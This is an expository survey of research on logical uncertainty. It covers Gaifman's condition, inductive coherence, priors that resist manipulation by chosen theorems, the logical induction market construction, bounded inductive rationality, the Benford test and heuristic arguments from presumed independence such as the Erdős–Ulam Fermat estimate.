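The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic that could serve as the design for a learning machine. The logic would need a language rich enough for science, and probabilities that are in some sense accessible. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how far these aims conflict when the language includes arithmetic.

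They first show that Gaifman's condition is much stronger than it looks. If credences are coherent with respect to Peano arithmetic and satisfy the condition for all sentences, then every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. The proof adds one quantifier ("for every" or "there is") at a time. Take a sentence "there is an x such that φ(x)", where a computer can check whether φ(x) holds for any given x. If the sentence is true, an example proves it from the axioms, so it has probability 1. If it is false, every instance has probability 0, so by the condition the whole sentence does too. The same step works for each further quantifier.

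Credences like these contain no uncertainty about arithmetic. No computer could calculate them, and they can't even be defined by a formula in the language of arithmetic, because the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

Mercier and his co-authors also find that one can adopt Gaifman's condition by accident. If every object in every possible world has a name in the language, the condition follows from the ordinary probability laws. That assumption is natural for a numbered sequence of observations. Avoiding the condition requires allowing worlds that contain unnamed objects and basing the probability laws on what the axioms prove instead of on what is true of the ordinary counting numbers.

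With that change, a program can approach coherent credences in the limit. Mercier and colleagues build an example by going through all sentences in order and adding each one to the theory unless the theory already refutes it. This produces a single complete theory, in which every probability is 0 or 1. Mixing several such theories that differ about empirical facts gives a prior that can learn from evidence. Demski's approximation had already shown that this kind of convergence is possible. The more important result is that no program can produce estimates for every sentence that rise steadily towards coherent credences, or that fall steadily towards them. A user therefore cannot rely on such a program, at any stage, for a guarantee that a probability is at least 0.3, or at most 0.3.

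Mercier and colleagues conclude that a limit without such guarantees is useless in practice. Scientists also rely on results that hold only in the limit, for example when they apply large-sample statistics to finite data, but they usually know something about how fast the error shrinks. As one solution, Mercier and colleagues suggest allowing impossible worlds and requiring only that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B. This rule is close to the one Garber used for old evidence, and it again leaves open what someone's credences should be before they learn the implication.

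### Inductive coherence

*Inductive Coherence* had tried to repair this weakness ten years earlier by putting requirements on the approximation itself. When a sequence of estimates is coherent only in the limit, the credence in a theorem can be arbitrary until someone proves it. The requirements were meant to make the estimates reflect patterns among theorems before anyone proves them.

Write Mₙ(A) for the credence in A at stage n. The requirements concern sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that some program can write down quickly, reaching the n-th sentence in a time polynomial in n. The estimates are inductively coherent if they meet three conditions:

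- Credence in a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each sentence in such a sequence provably implies the next, Mₙ(φₙ) settles on some value.
- If three such sequences are matched so that, at every n, the theory proves that exactly one of the three n-th sentences is true, their credences at stage n approach a total of 1.

The following results depend mostly on the third condition. If every sentence φₙ in a sequence is a theorem, matching the sequence with two sequences of contradictions shows that Mₙ(φₙ) must approach 1, even if the shortest proofs grow so fast that nobody could have found the proof of φₙ by stage n. Similarly, if φₙ and ψₙ are always provably equivalent, Mₙ(φₙ) − Mₙ(ψₙ) approaches 0. The estimates are also coherent in the limit, because the condition covers sequences that repeat one sentence forever, which a program can write down quickly.

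A modified version of Demski's process, designed to meet these conditions, draws random programs instead of random sentences. It reads each program's output as a list of claims and accepts or rejects the list as a whole. At stage 10, for example, it draws 1,024 programs, runs each for 1,024 steps, and looks for contradictions using proofs up to length 1,024. If some short program lists a pattern of theorems, the process is very likely to draw it at a late enough stage. By then, the search has exposed the earlier programs that conflict with it, so the process accepts the list, including theorems that nobody has yet proved.

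The guarantee covers the number of stages, not the time each one takes. Taken literally, a credence at stage 10 is an average over all possible sets of 1,024 programs with 1,024 bits each, and there are more than 2^1,000,000 such sets. Inductive coherence also does not ensure a credence near 0.1 that a distant digit of pi is a 7, because none of its conditions requires the estimates to match how often similar sentences are true. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that the institute had found ways to recognise provable relations and ways to match frequencies, but had difficulty doing both at once.

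### Misled by true theorems

Another weakness of dropping worlds as proofs arrive is that the probabilities depend on the order of the proofs. Suppose a mathematician assigns A and B a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so that each of the four combinations of true and false has probability 1/4. If the first proof shows that B implies A, it removes the case where B is true and A is false. A is true in two of the three remaining cases, so its probability rises to 2/3. If the first proof instead shows that A implies B, it removes the case where A is true and B is false, and the probability of A falls to 1/3.

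If A and B are both true, both implications are true, so whoever chooses which one to show first chooses which way the mathematician's credence moves. The same person can continue with more theorems that the mathematician has not recognised as theorems. If each seems independent of A and has a credence of 1/2, proving that A implies the first, then the second, then the third lowers the credence in A from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9. After ten such proofs it is 1/1,025, although A is true and every proof was sound.

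The example generalizes to any credences that a program can compute, that respect "and", "or" and "not", and that give no theorem a credence of 0. Demski gives the proof, due mainly to Garrabrant, in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. For any sentence x with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, some theorem t has a credence of at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise a program could separate provable sentences from refutable ones by checking whether their credence given x was above 1/2, and logicians have proved that no program can separate them.

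Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t". Learning this rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of the credence in x, but none of the cases where x is false. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half. Similarly, learning the theorem "c implies x", for a suitably chosen refutable sentence c, at least doubles the odds. By repeating these steps, someone can push the credence as close to 0 or 1 as they like, and back again.

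Lowering one's credence in this way is often sensible. The Banach–Tarski theorem shows that, given the axiom of choice, a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Demski suggests that learning this might reasonably reduce someone's confidence in the axiom. However, it is a mistake to treat each surprising consequence as if nobody had selected it.

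Demski mainly worries that reasoners could mislead themselves, since anyone who searches for proofs has to choose where to look next. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches why even a selector with too little computing power to find theorems that halve the odds can still mislead a reasoner. For example, if each theorem removes only a tenth of the credence in x, seven of them more than halve its odds.

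One natural defence is to model how the proofs were selected. Someone who sees only blue balls from a pit will draw a different conclusion if they know that a friend is picking out the blue ones. Demski liked the comparison but had not found a good way to apply it to proofs. He also noticed a conflict with self-modification. An agent that doesn't update on proofs by Bayes' rule would expect, by its own current credences, to do better if it rewrote itself to do so, and this change would make it easier to steer.

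### Eisenstat's answer

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that resists this kind of steering, and Demski explains it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The construction again draws a random sequence of sentences from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence S a positive weight μ(S). It discards a sentence only if simple true-or-false reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" shows that it conflicts with earlier ones. A program can always check this in finite time, so it can compute the prior to any desired accuracy.

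The new idea is to treat the sequence as the order in which truths are announced. When someone proves a theorem, the reasoner updates on the fact that this sentence came next, not just that it is true. Garrabrant's argument relied on updates of the second kind. In the small language above, an announcement that A implies B would still leave A at 3/8, because "not B" might come next and rule out A. But A itself might also come next, and no number of announced implications can remove that chance unless they settle A.

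As long as A is unsettled, its probability therefore stays between μ(A) and 1 − μ(not A). If μ(A) is 0.1, no selection of theorems can push A's probability below 0.1 without refuting A, whereas the ten proofs in the earlier example pushed it below 0.001. Demski also shows that the credences converge even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. The limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If the announced sentences include all the theorems of a theory, the limit is coherent with respect to that theory.

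This protection is weak for most sentences. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 0.01. A reader of Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objects that someone could still move the credence in all the others across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The objection is serious because mathematics has many infinite families of similar sentences, and there is no good reason to protect only a few members of a family.

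The reasoner also doesn't learn how the selector chooses theorems. Under the prior, the next theorem is a draw from the same fixed distribution, however many one-sided theorems have come up. In the ball pit, this is like seeing a hundred blue balls in a row and still expecting the next to come from an ordinary mixture. Before the proofs arrive, the reasoner also misses any contradiction that takes more than simple true-or-false reasoning to find. Since a program can approximate the prior's coherent limit, the Sawin–Demski result also applies here: the reasoner will never become certain of some true universal claims, however many instances it sees.

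## Logical induction

In Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction, credences come to respect provable relations between sentences before anyone proves them, and they match how often similar sentences are true. MIRI had previously been unable to combine these two properties. Both follow from one requirement, a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. No efficiently computable betting strategy may win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor is any sequence of credences that meets this requirement.

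### Prices, theorems and traders

The theory treats credences as prices, so a credence of 0.4 is a price of 40 cents. On day n, each sentence φ has a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1, at which anyone can buy or sell a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. A "day" is a stage of the calculation and could take centuries.

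A second program, the deductive process, publishes theorems. By day n it has published a finite set of sentences, Dₙ, and it never removes any. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. The process is slow, and a good reasoner should price theorems accurately before the process publishes them.

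The published theorems limit what a share could still turn out to be worth. A world is plausible on day n if every sentence in Dₙ is true in it and it follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still contain a contradiction that nobody has found.

Suppose φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and someone buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. The purchase costs $1.20 and the sale brings in 60 cents, so the order costs 60 cents. Whoever sells a share without owning one owes $1 if the sentence is true. The order's value therefore depends on the world.

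| φ | ψ | Value of φ shares | Owed on ψ shares | Cash paid | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $3.00 | $2.00 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| true | false | $3.00 | $0 | $0.60 | $2.40 |
| false | true | $0 | $2.00 | $0.60 | −$2.60 |
| false | false | $0 | $0 | $0.60 | −$0.60 |

At the market's prices, the order is worth 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.6 = 0, and the same is true of every order on the day someone places it. Its possible payoffs change when theorems rule out worlds. If the deductive process outputs "ψ implies φ", the world in the third row is ruled out, and the largest possible loss falls from $2.60 to $0.60.

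A trader is a program that outputs a strategy for each day. The strategy is a rule that sets the size of each order based on the prices up to and including that day. An efficiently computable trader outputs its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The size of each order must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never makes an order jump.

One simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". If they cost 40 and 45 cents, it buys 0.05 shares of the cheaper sentence and sells 0.05 shares of the more expensive one. The shares cancel out in every plausible world, leaving a profit of a quarter of a cent. If the gap never closes, the trader can repeat this every day without risk. The strategy doesn't depend on whether φ is true or what φ means.

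A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 100, the most the trader could have lost is the $49.50 it had spent by day 99. From day 100 on, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

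A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose a theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the 20 shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. This is much easier to satisfy than the standard in the classic Dutch book argument, where a bookmaker who has looked up one digit of pi can show that a bettor is irrational. A trader who knows one digit can still win once against a logical inductor, but the criterion is violated only if a trader could keep profiting from a pattern forever.

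### A sentence about its own price

Without the continuity requirement, there might be no safe prices. Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves can produce a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If χ costs 30 cents, it is true, and buyers make 70 cents a share. If it costs 50 cents or more, it is false, and sellers keep the whole price. A trader whose orders could change abruptly with the price could buy a share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any other price, and so profit whatever the price was.

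A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less and sell one at 51 cents or more, with its order changing linearly in between, so that it buys half a share at 49.5 cents and nothing at 50. Any continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. In effect, it responds to prices with only limited precision.

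Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches 50 cents. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of the threshold it is on. They compare this to someone whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner and asks, "Will your credence in this claim be below 80% at ten tomorrow?" Being confident that the answer is yes would make the answer no, and vice versa, which pushes the person's credence towards 80%.

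### How the algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm needs a list of all the efficiently computable traders. No program can determine in general which programs are fast, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program fails to produce a valid strategy within its limit, it makes no trade that day.

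The algorithm then gives each trader a budget. A trader with a budget of $1 could not begin with the full order in the table, because it might lose $2.60. The algorithm therefore divides the order by 2.6, so the trader buys about 1.15 shares of φ and sells about 0.77 of ψ. A trader stops trading if its plausible losses ever use up its whole budget. Each trader appears in the algorithm many times, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so some budget is large enough never to restrict it.

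Next, the algorithm combines all these versions into one trading firm. The k-th trader joins on day k, and the firm multiplies the orders of that trader's version with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that. If any trader could exploit the market, its contribution to the firm would grow without limit, while the others could lose at most $2 between them. The firm would then exploit the market too. The algorithm therefore only has to set prices that the firm cannot exploit.

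Each day it looks for prices at which the firm's order can gain almost nothing in any world. Such prices exist because of how the firm's orders respond to prices. Suppose a rule raises the price of every sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, within the limits of $0 and $1. The firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the adjusted prices do too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it can't make a profit.

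A program may not be able to find that list exactly, but it can search through lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough. On day n, the algorithm accepts prices that let the firm gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, so the firm can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and less than $1 in total. Since the firm can't exploit the market, no efficiently computable trader can.

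### Why prices settle down

The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges. Suppose a sentence's price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 40 cents and sell it when the price next rose above 60. Each round would bring in at least 20 cents, so after a thousand rounds the trader would be at least $200 ahead, whether or not the sentence is true.

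This strategy needs two repairs. Its orders change abruptly with the price, so the trader should instead buy gradually as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, until it owns a full share, and sell gradually as the price rises from 55 to 60 cents. This still guarantees a profit of at least 10 cents a round.

The trader must also limit its risk. If it bought 10 shares during one dip, 100 during the next and 1,000 during the one after that, it would profit on every batch, but it would stake more each time and its plausible losses would have no limit. It therefore keeps track of what it owns and never holds more than one share, so it never has more than 45 cents at risk. Its profits still grow without limit, which means it exploits the market. The trader is also efficiently computable, because a program can write down its strategy quickly. No efficiently computable trader can exploit a logical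 inductor, so the price must converge.

### What else follows

Similar arguments show that the limiting credences are coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then make 5 cents a day. Demski's random theories had already achieved coherence in the limit, so the more important results are about the credences before proofs are found.

Logical inductors meet the conditions of inductive coherence, so if a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs take. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and repeat. The waits may be enormous, but the definition of exploitation sets no time limit.

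For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input. Running the program proves the claim for any one input. For large n, the price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is nevertheless close to $1 by day n, long before anyone could finish the run. The prices of the three possible outputs also approach a total of $1, even if nobody can tell which output is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

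Logical inductors also give sensible credences about remote digits of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can select digits among which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Under this assumption, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If it kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy at those times and gain about 2 cents a share on average.

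Logical inductors are well calibrated in the sense that, among sentences they assign a probability near 80%, the proportion that are true approaches 80% if it converges. But it might not converge. For example, the truth of one sentence might depend on whether a remote digit of pi is even, the truth of the next 10 on another digit, the truth of the next 100 on a third, and so on. If the digits are unpredictable, each sentence should get a probability of about 50%. But if the block of a million sentences turns out to be true, at least 90% of all the sentences so far will be true, and the reasoner will look badly calibrated even though its probabilities were reasonable. When a reasoner can learn whether earlier sentences were true before assigning a probability to the next one, its average error does approach zero.

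The credence in a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence sank towards zero. A trader could spend 50 cents on one share, 25 cents on the next, 12.5 cents on a third, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares without ever spending more than $1. Because the theory can't refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth $1. This counts as exploitation even if no share ever pays out. Counting such gains stops the reasoner from becoming certain without proof, though some people may find it odd.

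The same holds for theories with infinitely many axioms. If the set theory ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor that starts with only the rules of logic gives a credence above 0 to all of ZFC's axioms being true together. Someone can therefore add axioms later by conditioning on them, and the result is still a logical inductor.

These results also apply to programs that may never stop. If every program in a sequence halts, and another program can list them quickly, the reasoner's credence on day n that the n-th program halts approaches 1 as n grows, however long the programs run. If the theory proves that each program in a sequence runs forever, the credence approaches 0. If a program runs forever but the theory can't prove it, the credence that it will eventually halt stays above 0, but the credence on day n that it will halt within f(n) steps approaches 0 for any computable function f.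 This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the reasoner never announces a final answer.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor's credence that it has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1, while the credence that it has no such proof of any length settles strictly between 0 and 1. A reasoner could achieve the first result by trusting every theory until someone refutes it. But given a sequence of inconsistent theories that a program can list quickly, logical inductors also come to distrust the n-th theory by day n, even if the contradiction takes much longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors have accurate credences about their own current prices and trust their later prices, except on paradoxical sentences.

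### What the criterion does not guarantee

All these properties hold only in the limit, and no program can calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would always be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. Someone could then run two searches at once, one for a proof of the sentence and one, across all margins, for a price that is still too low after the calculated day. The first search would succeed if the sentence is a theorem, and the second would succeed if it isn't, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. Together the searches would determine whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do for a theory like Peano arithmetic.

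A logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything. The market still meets the criterion if someone changes every price to zero on day 23, or even on each of the first million days. Early prices can also violate basic rules of probability. On day 17, the price of "φ and ψ" could be 12 cents while the price of ψ is 1 cent, and dividing the first by the second would give a conditional probability of 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such values at 1. A particular algorithm might behave better than the criterion requires, depending on details such as the order in which it lists the traders.

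The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Only the traders have to run in polynomial time. To check one list of prices, the algorithm may have to consider every combination of true and false for the sentences in the firm's order, and it may have to check many lists each day. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". They compare the algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis and which no computer can carry out. But practical methods that combine many predictors use a similar idea and often work well. In their 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying something similar with very simple traders, a narrow subject and approximate prices, but they leave that experiment to others.

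The algorithm also doesn't select which questions to work on, and a user who wants a good credence in Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't direct its computation towards that question. This leaves Savage's problem about the effort that thinking takes unsolved, and it is one of several difficulties with using logical induction to make decisions.

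Logical inductors also fail Gaifman's condition, as the example of consistency shows, and no program can approach their limiting credences steadily from below. These objections are weaker than the others because every computable method that is coherent in the limit has the same two faults.

The theory makes some progress on the problem of old evidence. Traders that join late can find patterns in theorems that the deductive process output long before, so old facts can support a newly considered pattern. But the algorithm finds new patterns only by trying every possible trader in turn, which is not how Einstein arrived at general relativity.

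*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies two further gaps. Logical induction sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve, and it gives no usable estimates of how much computation a task needs. With a theory that did both, people could predict the results of some machine-learning experiments without running them. Logical induction doesn't allow this because it describes what a reasoner will eventually achieve, not what it can achieve with a given computer.

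### Variants and rivals

The construction also works for other kinds of traders. Limiting them to about n² steps produces what Garrabrant and colleagues call "dumber" inductors, which run faster. The sentences can also describe things outside mathematics, such as the pixels of a webcam image, and one market could cover both images and arithmetic. In another version, traders see random samples of "true" and "false" drawn according to the prices, instead of the prices themselves.

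An older alternative, the Markov logic network, combines logic with probability in a network of connected statements. It suits limited subjects but not long computations, because it needs a separate node for every intermediate state of the program. Working out the probabilities is then hardly easier than running the program. Logical induction avoids this problem, but how a logical inductor updates its credences is not very transparent, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They leave open whether a more principled account of the individual steps is possible.

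*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies similar ideas to choices instead of credences. One of its examples, much like Savage's, is a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of pi. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6, and the theory explains why.

Their agent faces an endless series of such choices. In each round it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward in each round. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions:

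- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

The second condition means that the agent can't keep ignoring an attractive promise without evidence that it is false. Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a new remote binary digit of pi and a sure payment x, which changes from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, tests of this hypothesis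 pay 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimates must also eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5.

The agent's estimates therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.5. Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn at least that much on average. It can do so only by taking the digit in almost all rounds where x is below 0.5 and the sure payment in almost all rounds where x is above 0.5.

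The theory also covers a problem in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical fact would know its choice in advance, and would then do better by choosing the other option. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a boundedly rational inductive agent can settle on the first option. A hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent must earn at least 0.5 on average. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for the second option fails every test, because the agent receives 0 whenever it takes that option.

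These guarantees, too, apply only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell people what odds to accept when betting with colleagues on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent also considers only the reward in the current round, not how its choice affects later rounds. When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle into any pattern that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. They can therefore cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. However, many patterns usually meet this standard, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

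Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, also sees a use for logical induction in games between programs. He describes FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A version with limited time either finds a proof or doesn't, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available. Levine suggests using the price of the sentence "the opponent cooperates". The agent can revise this number as theorems arrive, but the criterion guarantees little about it in a single encounter, since it allows any price on any one day.

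## Estimates from patterns and presumed independence

The logical induction criterion allows any probability for a statement on any single day, yet people can often give a sensible probability for an unproved statement straight away. One way is to ask how often similar statements are true.

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues turned this idea into a test for programs that assign probabilities. The test uses a sequence of numbers that grows extremely fast. The first is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of powers, 3 to the 3 to the 3 and so on, with that many threes. Nobody is ever likely to know its first digit. The program must quickly give a probability that the n-th number begins with a 1.

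Every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, which says that a fraction log₁₀(1 + 1/d) of the numbers begin with the digit d. A number begins with a 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103. For powers of 3, these fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the fraction that begin with a 1 approaches log₁₀ 2. Among the first twenty powers, it is six out of twenty, or 0.3. To pass the Benford test, the probabilities a program assigns to a first digit of 1 must approach log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

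### Choosing a reference class

Anyone can pass the test by writing 0.30103 into the program, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version, which covers every sequence of sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. Such a sequence has a probability p, and no quick program can select a subsequence in which the share of true sentences differs from p by more than chance would explain. The permitted gap shrinks roughly as 1/√m for a selection of m sentences. It is wider for longer programs, because there are more of them and some will find larger gaps by chance.

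The difficulty is that every sentence belongs to many classes, and the share of true sentences varies between them. The algorithm in the paper handles this by testing each candidate probability against pairs of short programs. Program X defines a class that contains the sentence, and program Y narrows it to a smaller class that still contains the sentence. The algorithm compares the candidate with the share of true sentences in the smaller class, counting only those it has had time to settle. The candidate's penalty is the length of X or the size of the mismatch, whichever is larger, where the mismatch is measured relative to what chance would produce and divided by the length of Y. For each candidate, the algorithm finds the Y that makes the penalty largest when X is then chosen to make it as small as possible. It picks the candidate with the smallest resulting penalty.

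Suppose the sentence belongs to a coin-like sequence with probability 0.3. For the candidate 0.3, X can be the sequence itself whatever Y is, because narrowing that sequence leaves the share of true sentences close to 0.3. The candidate 0.5 has no equally good X when Y is the program for the sequence. Any short X leaves a class in which about 30% of sentences are true, so the mismatch with 0.5 grows as more of them are settled, and a long X is penalized for its length. The algorithm's answers therefore approach 0.3.

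Whether it passes the original Benford test depends on an unproved conjecture that no fast program can distinguish the first digits of these enormous numbers from coin tosses. The guarantee also holds only in the limit. An algorithm that had to learn the frequency from this sequence alone could not get past the third number, so any useful early estimate has to come from a broader class, such as all powers of 3.

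This algorithm has an explicit bound on its running time. If it may spend T steps trying to settle the N-th sentence, it answers within about T × N⁴ × log T steps. But its probabilities for related sentences need not be consistent with each other. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any program could pass the general test while its probabilities also approached coherence. Logical inductors, introduced a year later, learn frequencies and become coherent in the limit, but they have no explicit bound on their running time.

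### The presumption of independence

A frequency doesn't explain why a statement should be true. Mathematicians often have an argument that does, even though it falls short of proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, identify one step that many such arguments share. When mathematicians know nothing about how two events are related, they treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities, then revise the answer if someone later finds a relation.

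Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both are true, which implies about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. But the two events are not independent. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime than a random number. Correcting for the known dependencies of this kind raises the estimate by about 30%.

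The same reasoning about x and x + 1 gives the same count, and again a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes. That is false, since one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two reasons for doubt. One is that the count of twin primes in some range might be unusually high or low by chance, which the estimated probability allows for. The other is that the estimate might leave out a relation that nobody has noticed. Because the probability doesn't account for this at all, a heuristic probability of 1 can be wrong.

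Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that, for over 75% of the conjectures, they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them. This measures how often they would be convinced, which is a much weaker standard than how often the arguments are right.

### Counting solutions to Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem makes a good test because the answer is known: aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave a heuristic argument for the theorem in 1971, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved it. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists their argument with similar ones from other fields, including one about patterns in Conway's Game of Life.

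Let a be at least as large as b. Then aⁿ + bⁿ lies above aⁿ and no higher than 2aⁿ, a range that holds aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b. About (2^(1/n) − 1) × a of them are n-th powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of whole numbers with both is

aⁿ × (a / aⁿ) × ((2^(1/n) − 1) × a / aⁿ) = (2^(1/n) − 1) / aⁿ⁻².

For n = 4 this is about 0.19/a². The sum of 1/a² over all a is finite, so the expected number of solutions is finite too, and it is small. No range contains a fourth power until a reaches 6. Allowing for this, Christiano and colleagues put the chance of any solution at 2.8%. They then revise the figure as they notice more.

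| Consideration | Chance of a solution for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| Independence alone | 2.8% |
| A check of a = 6 finds no solution | 2.3% |
| A multiple of a smaller solution is not a new chance | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

For the check in the second row, the only fourth power between 6⁴ = 1,296 and twice that is 7⁴ = 2,401, and the difference, 1,105, is not a fourth power. After a modest number of such checks, the chance of a solution falls to about 0.01%, because larger values of a contribute so little.

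For n = 3, the expected number of solutions for each a is about 0.26/a. The sum of 1/a grows without limit, so the heuristic gives a probability of 1 that solutions exist. It predicts only about one solution among numbers up to 100 and about three up to a million, but in fact there are none. Under the heuristic, the chance of finding none up to a million is about 5%, which is suspicious but not decisive.

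An algebraic formula turns any solution for n = 3 into a larger one that is not simply a multiple of the first. Closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So the chances of a solution at different sizes are not independent. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

Christiano and colleagues regard this as unusual. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the same kind of count suggests that solutions are rare but exist, and they do, although Euler had conjectured that there were none. The count doesn't distinguish the two equations, so someone has to find an algebraic argument that does.

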